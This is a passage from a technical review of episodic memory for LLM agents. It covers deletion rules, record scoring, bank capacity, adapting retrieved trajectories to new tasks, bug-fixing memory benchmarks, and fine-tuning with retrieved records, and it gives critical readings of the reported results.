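The program deletes a record if its average $U_i \le \beta$, but only after about five retrievals, since an average over one or two tasks would be mostly luck. With the ground-truth judge, EHRAgent's threshold is $\beta = 0.7$, which is demanding for an agent that answers only about 40% of questions correctly. Judging by the accuracy and the bank's final size, the rule deleted roughly 30% of the records added.

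The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly and the final number of records for each rule in the first version of the study. The weak judge is the model's approval, and the reliable judge is the ground truth. Each judge is used both to select which records enter the bank and to rate their usefulness.

| Deletion rule | EHRAgent, weak judge | EHRAgent, reliable | AgentDriver, weak judge | AgentDriver, reliable | CIC-IoT, weak judge | CIC-IoT, reliable |
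|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 (1,881) | 38.9 (1,012) | 37.0 (1,161) | 50.9 (1,178) | 60.7 (1,083) | 63.3 (860) |
| Few retrievals | 30.3 (379) | 39.0 (302) | 36.4 (426) | 50.9 (467) | 59.6 (163) | 61.8 (148) |
| Low usefulness | 32.0 (1,818) | 42.7 (784) | 34.0 (1,019) | 51.8 (846) | 53.1 (1,115) | 67.7 (755) |
| Combined | 29.5 (377) | 42.9 (248) | 35.6 (372) | 49.8 (323) | 53.8 (160) | 63.5 (82) |

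Deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the memory banks by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points. The agents evidently got most of their benefit from a small part of each bank.

Deleting by usefulness helped all three agents when the judge was reliable. With the weak judge, it lowered AgentDriver's score by three points and CIC-IoT Agent's by almost eight (about 90 correct answers). It also didn't shrink CIC-IoT Agent's bank, because the judge approved more new attempts, though fewer of them were correct. A judge that misses a certain kind of mistake gives high scores to the records that cause it, and may delete records that would have prevented it. Deletion by retrieval count needs no judge, so it is safer when nobody can check the results.

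The paper's formula for the combined rule doesn't match its results. The formula multiplies the two conditions, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if not, so the program would delete only records that meet both. That would delete fewer records than either rule alone, so EHRAgent's bank should have stayed at around 784 records or more. The reported bank has 248, fewer than either rule leaves by itself. This fits a rule that deletes a record if it meets either condition, which is also how Ida describes the combined rule. Checking the released code would confirm or refute this, but the sizes are hard to explain in any other way.

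Ida's figures from the revised version show similar effects of deletion for the three original agents. But for RegAgent, even with a reliable judge, deleting by usefulness lowered success from 71.0% to 69.8%, and deleting rarely retrieved records lowered it to 67.7%. In a task like RegAgent's, almost any accurate example gives information about the hidden weights, so there may be few bad records to remove.

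### Why deletion can improve accuracy

Deleting some records helps even when the reliable judge controls entry and every new record is a success. Xiong and colleagues explain the improvement by what they call misaligned experience replay. Some records seem to match the task well, but the agent's output turns out quite different from theirs. Such a record takes up one of the few places in the prompt without giving the agent an answer to follow.

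To measure this, they find the retrieved record whose output is most similar to the agent's for each task. They then separate the tasks where the program eventually deleted that record from those where it kept it. In EHRAgent, the two groups have comparable input similarity, but output similarity is much lower for the deleted records. The other two agents show similar patterns.

The measurement shows which records the rule removes, but not why accuracy rises. The rule deletes records whose tasks often fail. Those records may have misled the agent, or they may just have resembled difficult questions. An agent that fails a task may well produce output unlike a correct record, whatever the reason for the failure, so separate evidence is needed to show that correct but ill-fitting records can cause harm.

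Xiong and colleagues also limited EHRAgent's bank to 100 records, the size of its original frozen bank. After each task, the program applied the retrieval-count rule, then deleted the record with the lowest average usefulness if the bank was still too large. The agent still did better than with the frozen bank. Both banks had the same capacity, so this improvement must come from which records the bank held, and the earlier gains were not due only to having more records.

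In another test, they sorted the EHRAgent and AgentDriver tasks into three groups by similarity and presented one group after another, so that the kind of task changed abruptly. Performance generally stayed close to its level with the original order. For EHRAgent, the combined rule did better than deletion by usefulness alone, probably because it also deletes records from earlier groups once the agent stops retrieving them.

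### Scoring a record by the tasks that used it

In their 2026 abstract, Xiong and colleagues describe the results of later tasks as "free quality labels" for stored memory. Sarukkai and colleagues had used the same idea to choose among successful trajectories, some of which are better examples than others. They score each trajectory $\tau$ by

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R(\tau)} o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{i \in R(\tau)} f_i(\tau)},$$

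where $R(\tau)$ is the set of tasks in which the agent retrieved the trajectory, $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times it did so in task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

For example, suppose the agent retrieved a record about heating a potato in three later tasks. It retrieved the record 8 times in one successful task, 4 times in another, and 24 times in a task that failed when it ran out of steps. Then

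$$Q = \frac{8 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 1 + 24 \cdot 0}{8 + 4 + 24} = \frac{12}{36} \approx 0.33,$$

although two of the three tasks succeeded. Failed episodes often run longest and so include the most searches, which means that failures tend to count for more than successes. A record that the agent retrieved in fewer than three tasks receives a neutral score, equal to the average success rate. Many records from the end of training probably fall into this group.

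$Q$ measures how often success accompanies a record, which can differ from how much the record helps. Suppose a record about heating raises success on difficult tasks from 50% to 70%, while a record about putting down a book appears in easy tasks that succeed 95% of the time with or without it. The second record gets a much higher score despite contributing nothing. The agent also sees several records at once, and the result counts toward all of their scores, regardless of which ones affected it.

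Measuring a record's actual effect requires running similar tasks with and without it. Reliably detecting a rise in success rate from 70% to 80% takes roughly 300 episodes with the record and 300 without it. Testing every record in a bank of 3,000 would therefore take about 1.8 million episodes, which is why researchers settle for an association.

Sarukkai and colleagues use the score in a way that makes the problem less serious. They run five agents on the same training tasks, each with its own bank. For each task that at least one agent solved, they keep the successful trajectory with the highest $Q$. The competing trajectories all solve the same task, so later agents probably retrieved them for tasks of similar difficulty. A trajectory can still score higher because it was in a better bank. Xiong and colleagues' usefulness rule compares every record with one fixed threshold, so it is more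 likely to delete useful records about difficult tasks.

The combined bank also has an advantage unrelated to $Q$. It includes a task if any of the five agents solved it, so it can cover difficult tasks missing from most of the individual banks. To separate the two effects, Sarukkai and colleagues built a second bank with the lowest-scoring successful trajectory for each task. This bank covers the same tasks but did worse at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, so selecting by score yields better examples in those environments. On InterCode-SQL, the high-scoring bank was ahead only at smaller sizes, so much of the final gain there may come from covering more tasks.

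### Copying the best bank

Scoring records one at a time does not measure how well they work together. Two excellent records of the same task may be less useful than one of them and a mediocre record of a different task. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore also select whole banks of records, using a reinforcement learning method called population-based training.

Five agents start with the same human-provided examples and fill separate banks. After 10 tasks, and again each time the number of tasks doubles, the program compares the agents' success rates since the last check. It replaces the worst bank with a copy of the best one. The two banks then diverge as their agents add different records.

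The first comparisons are unreliable. Over 10 tasks, the measured success rate of an agent that succeeds 73% of the time has a standard error of 14 points, so the program can easily delete a good bank. By the last check in ALFWorld, after 2,560 tasks, the program can use the latest 1,280 tasks, and the standard error for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is below one point. Sarukkai and colleagues saw occasional drops in success while the banks were small, which they attribute to these poor early estimates.

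The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed after the full training period.

| Method | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Plain growth | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Copying the best bank | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Choosing records by $Q$ | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both | 93 | 82 | 69 |

Most of the improvement on ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL came from simply storing successes. On ALFWorld, curation added four points over plain growth, or five to six of the 134 test tasks, and the 93% score has an uncertainty of three points. The clearest gain is on Wordcraft, where choosing records by $Q$ added eight points, or about 40 of 500 tasks. Copying the best bank had no effect there by itself and seems to have reduced the benefit of $Q$, possibly because the copied banks contained less varied records.

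Curation may not help an agent with little experience. After only 100 ALFWorld training tasks, the two methods together reached 81%, compared with 84% for plain growth. They also need about five times as many language model calls during training, but no extra calls during testing. Sarukkai and colleagues spent about $3,000 on model calls for all three environments, so curation is affordable in research. Five parallel runs could be much harder to arrange for an agent that trains on real websites or machines.

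### When the bank is full

When a memory bank with a fixed capacity is full, the program must delete a record for each new one it adds, before knowing which records the agent will need. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, tested this choice separately from the later search for records. The test was about recalling facts, so it is only indirect evidence about episodes.

In each of 300 trials, a program reads ten short facts one at a time and then receives two questions. It can keep five facts and show three of them for each question. If $B$ is the set of facts still in the bank and $S$ is the set that the search returns, then $S$ is part of $B$, so for the fact $x$ that answers the question

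$$P(x \in S) \le P(x \in B).$$

No search method can find the needed fact more often than the program retains it. A program that kept the latest five facts still had the needed one 46.8% of the time. A simple search by shared words and a search by embeddings each found it 46.8% of the time. All 319 failures of the word search occurred because the program had already deleted the fact.

Huang also shows that a comparison can easily confuse the effect of deletion with the effect of search. A program that kept all ten facts and searched them by question found the right one every time, while one that kept five facts and always showed the latest three found it 31.3% of the time. Searching by question accounts for only 15.5 points of the 68.7-point gap, and having all ten facts available accounts for the other 53.2. A memory system that searches an agent's whole history can therefore appear to search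 much better than a limited one simply because it has more records to search.

Keeping the latest records works only if the agent needs them soon. In Huang's test, the program always still had the fact it needed if at most two others had arrived after it, and never did if six or more had. A rule that used information about which facts were irrelevant raised retention to 70.3%, but an ordinary agent doesn't have that information.

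With 300 questions about real text, retention again limited accuracy, though a better search became more useful. When the program kept every sentence, searching by embeddings found the right one 97.7% of the time and searching by shared words 91.7%. When it kept only the latest five sentences, embeddings scored 53.3%, the most any search could achieve, and shared words scored 51.7%.

The limit is less severe for episodes, because one record can often stand in for another. If the program deletes one of a dozen heat-and-place episodes, the agent can use the other eleven, whereas a deleted fact may have no substitute. Deletion is riskier for rare tasks, which may have only one or two records. A rule based on recent retrievals is especially likely to remove these, since the agent seldom needs them.

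*Closing the Feedback Loop*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, describes the same difficulty for rules that an agent extracts from experience in changing conditions. Old rules can mislead the agent after conditions change, but if the program discards them, the agent has nothing to fall back on when the old conditions return. *REM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, deals with part of this problem at recall rather than deletion. It treats storing, recalling and forgetting as separate decisions, and its agent recalls past experience only when it is struggling, so an unhelpful record does no harm while the work is going well.

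Disk space is seldom a good reason to delete text records permanently. An ALFWorld record takes up roughly five kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would fit in about half a gigabyte. A program can move a doubtful record to an archive that the agent doesn't search, then restore it if the agent starts to fail at that kind of task.

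## Adapting a retrieved episode to the new task

Even when the search returns the best record in the bank, the agent has to work out which parts apply to the new task. An ALFWorld agent that copies "take mug 1 from countertop 1" in a kitchen without that mug gets the reply "Nothing happens" and can try something else. In an office system, the old file and the old recipient usually still exist, so a copied command may run without an error and do the wrong thing.

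### What carries over from an old task

In an invented example, the bank holds an episode in which an agent had to email the approved travel expenses for March to Priya Nair. The agent opened a spreadsheet in the travel folder, noticed it was a draft and found the final version. It removed the unapproved rows, compared the total with the ledger, exported a PDF, sent it and checked the Sent folder. The new task is to email the approved training costs for June to the head of the sales team.

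| In the old record | In the new task |
|---|---|
| Use the final version of the spreadsheet | Still applies |
| Remove unapproved rows, compare the total with the ledger | Still applies |
| The file "March_final" in the travel folder | Search for the June training file |
| Priya Nair | Look up who heads the sales team |
| A total of £18,420 | Calculate it again |
| Opening the draft first | Leave it out |

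A binding is a value that belongs to one task only, such as a name, date, file path or record number. Rebinding is finding the right value for the new task. The record doesn't mark which words are bindings, so an agent that follows it too closely could send Priya the March travel expenses again without any command failing. In a long trajectory, the old path and name may appear in a dozen steps, among wrong turns and outdated observations, while the new task is described in a single sentence.

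### A note written for the new task

*Beyond Retrieval*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, tests adaptation separately from retrieval. Its frozen bank holds 623 trajectories whose results passed the environment's own checker. They come from WebArena, AppWorld and WorkArena, a set of office tasks that agents carry out in a browser. From each trajectory, Li and colleagues made up to four new tasks that keep the procedure but change none, a few or many of the bindings, for a total of 2,391 test tasks. They used only kinds of task at which the agent without memory sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so that experience could improve the results.

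For each new task, an embedding search returns five candidates from the mixed bank, and a language model picks one. The agent then receives that record in one of three forms: the raw trajectory, a general summary that a model wrote before seeing the new task, or a short note that a model writes after reading the trajectory, the new task and the first observation. The summary and the note have the same length limit. The next table shows the note's four fields filled in for the June task.

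| Field | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow invariant | The steps that still apply | Find the final spreadsheet, remove unapproved rows, compare the total with the ledger, export, send |
| Bindings to re-obtain | The values the agent must find again | File, month, total, recipient |
| Applicability conditions | When to use the procedure and when to ignore it | Only if a final version exists and lists approvals |
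| Verification guardrail | The check to make before finishing | Open the sent message and confirm the recipient and attachment |

The writer can't use any tools, so the note can list the head of sales as something to look up but can't supply the name. The agent has to take extra steps to find it.

The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced the stored trajectories, chose the records, wrote the notes and carried out the tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent over three runs of each task.

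| What the agent receives | WebArena | WorkArena | AppWorld | Average | API calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.5 | 36.6 | 47.1 | 38.4 | 24.6 | 15,200 |
| General summary | 40.2 | 45.9 | 57.6 | 47.9 | 20.8 | 8,100 |
| Raw trajectory | 43.8 | 49.6 | 61.4 | 51.6 | 21.9 | 18,400 |
| Note for the new task | 54.7 | 60.4 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 16.7 | 9,400 |

The raw trajectory helps a good deal, and the note adds another 10.7 points with about half as many tokens, even counting everything the note's writer reads and produces. The totals come to only about 600 tokens per call, which is low for an agent that reads web pages. They may leave out text the model reprocesses at each step, so the ratio between the rows is more informative than the totals.

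The note also beats the general summary by 14.4 points, although both describe the same record at about the same length. The main difference is that the note is written with access to the new task. The note also includes instructions for the agent to look values up and check its result, which might help by themselves. Li and colleagues did not test the four fields separately.

### Longer records and more changed values

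The next table shows the gain over no memory, in percentage points, for tasks grouped by the number of actions in the chosen trajectory.

| Actions in the trajectory | Raw trajectory | General summary | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 18.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 |
| 11–20 | 14.1 | 11.3 | 20.4 |
| 21–35 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| More than 35 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Harder tasks tend to have longer trajectories. Without memory, the agent completed 55.2% of the tasks in the first group and 18.9% in the last, so the decline in memory's benefit may reflect difficulty as well as length. Difficulty can't easily explain why the raw trajectory loses most of its benefit while the note keeps more than half.

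The second comparison is more direct because the researchers chose how much to change. A small change affects one binding; a medium change affects two or three bindings, or one central requirement; and a large change affects at least four bindings, or both the task's main object and the starting state.

| Change from the stored task | Number of tasks | Raw trajectory | General summary | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
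| None | 623 | 26.9 | 18.2 | 29.6 |
| Small | 602 | 19.3 | 15.6 | 28.6 |
| Medium | 588 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 24.5 |
| Large | 578 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 20.1 |

When nothing has changed, the agent can almost replay the old trajectory, and the note is only 2.7 points better. After a large change, the raw trajectory barely helps. Two annotators examined these cases and found that agents with the raw trajectory used an old value that conflicted with the new task in 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents with the note. Agents found and used the correct new values in 31.7% of tasks with the raw trajectory and 77.8% with the note.

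These tables don't exactly match the main results. The note's overall gain is 23.9 points, but no group in the length table gains more than 21.9, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Weighting the groups in the second table by size gives gains of 25.8 points for the note and 12.5 for the general summary, compared with 23.9 and 9.5 in the main results. Some tasks may be missing from the length table, or the figures may come from different runs. The differences are two or three points, far smaller than the raw trajectory's fall from 26.9 to 2.2.

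### Choosing one record from five

A good note is of little use if it is about the wrong record. The embedding search placed the trajectory the new task was based on among its five candidates for 95.6% of tasks, but ranked it first for only 78.9%. In the reranking step, a language model compares short descriptions of the five candidates with the new task and picks one. It picked that trajectory for 91.7% of tasks, and a trajectory with a usable procedure, whether that one or another, for 94.8%.

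| Record used for the note | Average success |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the five | 44.8% |
| First in the embedding search | 56.1% |
| Language model's choice | 62.3% |
| Perfect choice of a usable record | 64.1% |

Letting a language model choose among the candidates, instead of picking one at random, adds 17.5 points, more than replacing the raw trajectory with the note does. Li and colleagues conclude that selection is not the main cause of the remaining failures, since a perfect choice would add only 1.8 points more. This conclusion holds when a language model already makes the choice.

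Writing a note might help even without any memory, because it gives the model an extra chance to think about the task before it acts. The random choices help to test this explanation. They pick the trajectory behind the task about 19% of the time. If success is around 64% in those cases, it must be around 40% with the other trajectories, close to the 38.4% without memory. The extra thinking therefore seems to add little, unless unsuitable trajectories do enough harm to hide its benefit.

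Every new task in the test has a stored trajectory that follows the same procedure, which favors agents that use memory. In an ordinary office, an agent's memory bank would often hold nothing that similar.

### Correcting only what is out of date

Sometimes the necessary change is much smaller. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, full trajectories cut a Qwen model's success on ALFWorld to 20.1%. These trajectories used an older form of the game's commands. A program corrected the commands from a fixed list of replacements, changing 19 of 877 lines. Success then rose to 82.1%, about ten points above the level without memory. Shortening the trajectories from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 without correcting the commands raised success only to 23.1%, so length had little to do with the failure. Newly collected trajectories already had the right commands and gave 79.9% success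 without editing.

A fixed list works because every task needs the same replacements and somebody knows what they are. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents that learn to use a tool before its interface changes. Their success rate was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten, compared with 97–100% when their experience was up to date. The agents with outdated experience still had the right content, such as the right participants, in their first attempt to write data in 95–100% of runs, so an agent can get all the names right and still fail because it uses an old command format.

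Bindings differ with every task, so most methods leave them to a language model. *AdaMEM* (2026) prompts the model to give one to three pieces of advice for the agent's current state, without copying from the retrieved episodes, and to mention weak or conflicting evidence. *XSkill* (2026) has a model rewrite each piece of experience with details from the new task and discard any piece that clearly doesn't apply. This gives the agent more specific instructions than a list of values to look up, but if the model gets a detail wrong, the agent receives the error as advice.

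Agents can often rebind correctly when the program has them obtain the new value. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) includes a small check with agents that operate graphical interfaces. Of 24 values that differed from every comparable value in the stored experience, the agents got 20 right and one wrong, and the check could not determine whether the other three were right. The check did not include a comparison with raw trajectories, so it is unclear how much the method contributed.

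Adapting a record after the task arrives makes the user wait. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with processing records in advance, which is faster at the moment of use but requires guessing what later tasks will need. In its tests of several memory systems with frozen banks and a small Qwen model, advice distilled in advance could beat raw trajectories on web tasks, but several of the systems did worse than raw trajectories on tasks with software tools. This is another reason to keep the raw trajectories in the bank, even if they are never shown to the agent.

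### Past runs as help with bug fixing

Bug fixing should suit episodic memory, since many bugs in a project involve the same files. To test this, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026, *SWE Context Bench*) built a benchmark, SWE-ContextBench, from real software projects. They started with 1,100 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench family and found 376 related tasks by following references that developers had left in bug reports and pull requests (proposed code changes). In at least 113 of these, one pull request fixes both the related bug and the original, so a correct stored fix would be close to the answer.

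The smaller Lite version has 99 related tasks and 300 stored runs, all from Python projects. Each task is labelled with the stored run that belongs with it, so researchers can give the agent the right run without making it search. Zhu and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent fixed 26.3% of the bugs without memory, 27.3% with the labelled run's raw trajectory and 34.3% with that run's closing summary, which averaged 217 tokens. When the agent had to choose a summary itself, it fixed only 22.2%.

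On the full set of 376 tasks, the correct summary improved all five tested agents by 1.1 to 5.3 points. The stored runs were not checked for successful bug fixes, because real projects also contain partial and failed attempts.

### Holding back details until the agent struggles

*REM*, by Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, uses the same 99 tasks and 300 stored runs. The paper describes the stored runs as solved, although Zhu and colleagues never verified that they were. For each run, a language model extracts details such as the files involved, the cause of the bug and the approach to the fix. A program arranges these details under four headings for finding the fault, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix. Each document averages 270 tokens.

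At the start of a new task, the program searches the documents by embedding, has a language model choose among the five nearest, and tells the agent to read the chosen one first. The search finds the labelled run for 66.7% of tasks. Unlike the note in *Beyond Retrieval*, the document is not tailored to the new task, so the agent has to adapt it.

The program also keeps the old run's edits and checks, up to 12,000 characters. It withholds them until the agent fails a test or other check, which it treats as a sign of struggle, and then adds them to the prompt for one turn. It ignores the agent's edits to its own test files when judging whether the agent is struggling. The short document stays in the prompt throughout.

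The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cost is in thousands of tokens per task, weighted by price, so output tokens count for more than tokens reused from the cache.

| What the agent receives | Bugs fixed | Cost | Runs of all 99 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 24.9% | 452 | 3 |
| Summary of an unrelated run | 23.2% | 431 | 1 |
| Summary of the labelled run | 23.2% | 378 | 1 |
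| Raw trajectory of the labelled run | 24.2% | 768 | 1 |
| Structured document of the labelled run | 26.3% | 463 | 1 |
| Retrieved document only | 26.9% | 374 | 3 |
| Document, plus edits from the agent's first code change | 25.3% | 423 | 3 |
| Document, plus edits after a failed check, kept | 24.9% | 353 | 3 |
| Document, plus edits after a failed check, removed (REM) | 27.6% | 374 | 3 |

Even with the correct raw trajectory, the agent fixed only as many bugs as it did without memory, and the cost rose by 70%. It took 50 turns instead of 70, so it explored less on its own. The correct summary also didn't produce the large benefit that Zhu and colleagues found. Both teams used the same model but different agent programs, and each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference.

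REM's success rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the agent without memory. Across 297 pairs of runs, REM succeeded 20 times where the agent without memory failed, and the reverse happened 12 times. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 22% of the time ($p = 0.22$), so the improvement is not statistically significant. The evidence for the 17% cost saving is stronger, but the document alone produces the same saving.

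The rules for recall matter less than their prominence in the design suggests. REM fixed 82 bugs over three runs, and the document alone fixed 80. Showing the edits early or leaving them in the prompt lowered the total to 75 or 74, so waiting to show the edits and later removing them mostly keeps them from doing harm. None of these differences is statistically significant either.

Chen and colleagues attribute the document's advantage to how much of it the agent uses. Agents mentioned 69% of the file and function names in the retrieved document, 46% of those in the correct summary and 27% of those in the raw trajectory. But they mentioned more names from the raw trajectory (about 18, against 7 or 8), so the percentages partly reflect how short the document is. The experiment also did not test a structured document from an unrelated run, so it is hard to tell whether information about the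 past bug helps or whether the four headings work as a checklist.

### Does memory hurt stronger agents?

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four more models from Anthropic. The table shows the percentage of bugs each one fixed.

| Model | No memory | Retrieved document | REM | Edits kept in the prompt | Correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 23.2 |
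| Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 50.5 |

The two strongest agents did worse with every form of memory, by 2.0 to 9.1 points. Their scores also fell when they were given the correct document, so poor retrieval can't fully explain the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that an old fix distracts an agent that would have found the fault by itself.

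The table has one run per model and condition, and each bug changes the score by about one point. Sonnet 4.5 without memory varied between 23 and 26 bugs over three runs. All four comparisons for a model also share one no-memory run. If Opus 4.8 was lucky in that run, every form of memory would look harmful, so its four losses are weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be. An agent's owner can find out whether memory helps a particular model by running it several times with and without memory.

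*VibeMemBench* (2026) suggests that strong agents don't always do worse with retrieved lessons. It has 111 coding tasks, each with a short lesson from an earlier bug in the same project. A model that could see the new task wrote each lesson, and a task entered the benchmark only if its lesson had helped a reference agent. Five other agents then tried each task four times. One gained nothing and the rest gained between 1.1 and 4.5 points, though every confidence interval includes zero. The two agents that scored highest without memory, at 76.8% and 79.1%, gained 3.6 and 1.1 points.

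Memory can still hurt on individual tasks, since an agent that already succeeds every time can only do the same or worse. *VibeMemBench* compares two agents that received the same records from existing memory systems. Both agents' results changed in 118 cases. In 64 of these, one agent improved and the other got worse, and in 61 of the 64 the agent that improved was the one with fewer successes without memory. Chance would produce some of this pattern because, with only four attempts per task, an agent that was unlucky without memory will tend to do better next time whatever the record contains, and a lucky one will tend to do worse.

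### A larger gain from adapted repairs

Past repairs helped more clearly in the system that Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reusing Past Repairs Through Hierarchical Trajectory Abstraction for Coding Agents*. A model divides each successful repair into finding the fault, planning the change, and making and checking it. It then describes each part at several levels of abstraction, from specific files and error messages to general strategies. For a new bug, the system retrieves descriptions of earlier repairs in the same project, and a model turns them into a plan for fixing the new bug.

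On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, these plans raised the success rate of a simple coding agent from 75.8% to 81.0%. With the plans, the agent fixed 33 bugs that it had missed without them and missed seven that it had fixed, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. One bug affected how dates worked with three kinds of database. Without a plan, the agent corrected the problem for two of the databases, while the plan called for a check of all three.

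On a harder selection of 125 tasks, the complete system fixed 80.0% of the bugs and a version with raw trajectories fixed 57.6%. Xu and colleagues report no result without memory on these tasks, so the raw trajectories may have hurt the agent or failed to help it. They also did not test a plan written without past repairs, which would show how much of the gain comes from planning alone.

### Why raw experience helped in one study and not the other

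The raw trajectory raised success by 13 points in *Beyond Retrieval*, but the correct trajectory made no clear difference in *REM*. The two studies differ in several ways that could each contribute to the difference in results.

One factor is how closely the old task matches the new one. Li and colleagues made their new tasks from the stored ones, so the procedure always carried over. But two bugs linked by a reference may have different causes and need different changes. Such pairs are closer to the tasks with large changes in Li and colleagues' test, where using the raw trajectory improved results by only 2.2 points.

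The stored runs also differ in quality. A checker had approved every trajectory in the office bank, but nobody had checked the coding runs, and Sonnet 4.5 fixes only about a quarter of the related bugs. If its success rate was similar on the original bugs, most of the "correct" trajectories end in a wrong fix.

Length is another possible explanation. The writer of the note uses an average of 9,400 tokens in total, including the whole trajectory it reads, so the office trajectories must be shorter than that on average. Coding runs are longer, averaging about 25,600 tokens in Zhu and colleagues' study and about 105,000 in Chen and colleagues', which estimates tokens from the number of characters. Length alone did little harm on ALFWorld, where 15,400 tokens of trajectories worked well once the commands were right, but it does seem to matter in coding. In *VibeMemBench*, removing random lines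 from long records that had lowered success recovered part of the loss, almost as much as removing lines that looked like stray instructions.

Agents may also need different information from memory depending on the task. An agent new to an office system has to discover which screens and commands lead to the result, and a past trajectory shows them. A coding agent already knows how to search files and run tests, but it needs to find the cause of the current bug, which an old run may not contain.

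One experiment would repeat the raw-trajectory test using only stored runs whose fixes pass their tests, to show how much the unchecked runs matter. A second would then give the agent the same runs as notes written for each new bug, to test whether adaptation helps with code as it did with office work.

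## Training a model to use retrieved episodes

A note written for the new task makes an old record easier for an unchanged model to use. Another option is to fine-tune the model with retrieved records in its prompt. If this works, the model learns to use records in general, including records of tasks it wasn't trained on.

### The training objective

Ordinary fine-tuning puts experience in the weights. For a set $D$ of successful trajectories, it minimises

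$$L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each action in the trajectories. Retrieval alone puts experience in the prompt and leaves the weights as they are. The combined method retrieves records for every training task as well, and places them in the prompt as a memory block $m_\tau$:

$$L_{\text{retrieval}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, m_\tau).$$

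Ferraz and colleagues count only the tokens of the agent's actions in this sum, so the model is not trained to reproduce the records.

Under the first objective, the model has to rely on its weights for whatever it can't infer about the next action from the history. Under the second, it can also lower its loss by using the relevant parts of a retrieved record. Suppose the task is to heat a mug, and a retrieved record contains "heat potato 1 with microwave 1". The record helps to predict the verb and the appliance, so training strengthens the model's tendency to take them from the record. But if the model copies "potato" and gives "mug" a probability of only 5%, the loss on that word is about 3.0, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 90%. The second objective therefore rewards reusing a procedure with new objects, which the model can't practise under ordinary imitation.

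However, the model can ignore the records if it is able to memorise the training tasks. Conversely, if the search returns the trajectory that the model is learning to imitate, the model's best strategy is to copy it word for word, so the search should exclude that trajectory.

Static retrieval keeps the extra training compute moderate because a whole episode can be one training text with the records at the start, whereas dynamic retrieval would need a separate text for every step.

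### Earlier control models

Two papers from 2024 applied the idea to control models. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* adds an external memory to a decision transformer, a model that treats control as predicting the next action in a sequence. *REGENT*, by Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, trains a model with 139 million weights to play games and control simulated robots. For each state, REGENT retrieves the 19 most similar states from expert demonstrations and the actions taken in them. During training, it never retrieves from the demonstration that the model is imitating.

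Their final policy mixes the trained model $\pi_\theta$ with a rule $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ that repeats the action from the nearest retrieved state:

$$\pi = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}} + \big(1 - e^{-10d}\big)\,\pi_\theta.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to that state, on a scale from 0 to 1. At $d = 0$ the agent only copies. At $d = 0.1$ copying has a weight of 37%, and at $d = 0.5$ less than 1%. In environments absent from training, this policy clearly outperformed an existing model that received retrieved examples only at test time. Without the copying rule, the policy did no better than random actions in those environments, so training with retrieved examples was not enough by itself. Language models at least start with some ability to follow examples.

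### Easy tasks in training, hard tasks at test

Ferraz and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four open models on the scripted expert's successful episodes of easy tasks, about 1,700 from ALFWorld and 2,200 from ScienceWorld. They tested the models on hard tasks of types absent from the fine-tuning data. With retrieval, the agents saw two records, chosen once per episode from a bank of the expert's attempts at hard tasks. Success rates on the hard tasks, in per cent, were as follows.

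| Environment and model | Retrieval, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning, retrieval only at test | Retrieval in training and at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| ScienceWorld, Ministral 3-8B | 18.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
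| ScienceWorld, Gemma 3-4B | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B | 6.3 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.7 |

Comparing the last two columns is the fairest test of training with retrieval, because both agents have the same records at test time. On ALFWorld, every model gained at least 19 points. The evidence from ScienceWorld is weaker. The long-context Qwen gained 17 points and Ministral gained 14, but the confidence interval for Ministral's gain starts at zero. The standard Qwen gained 6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

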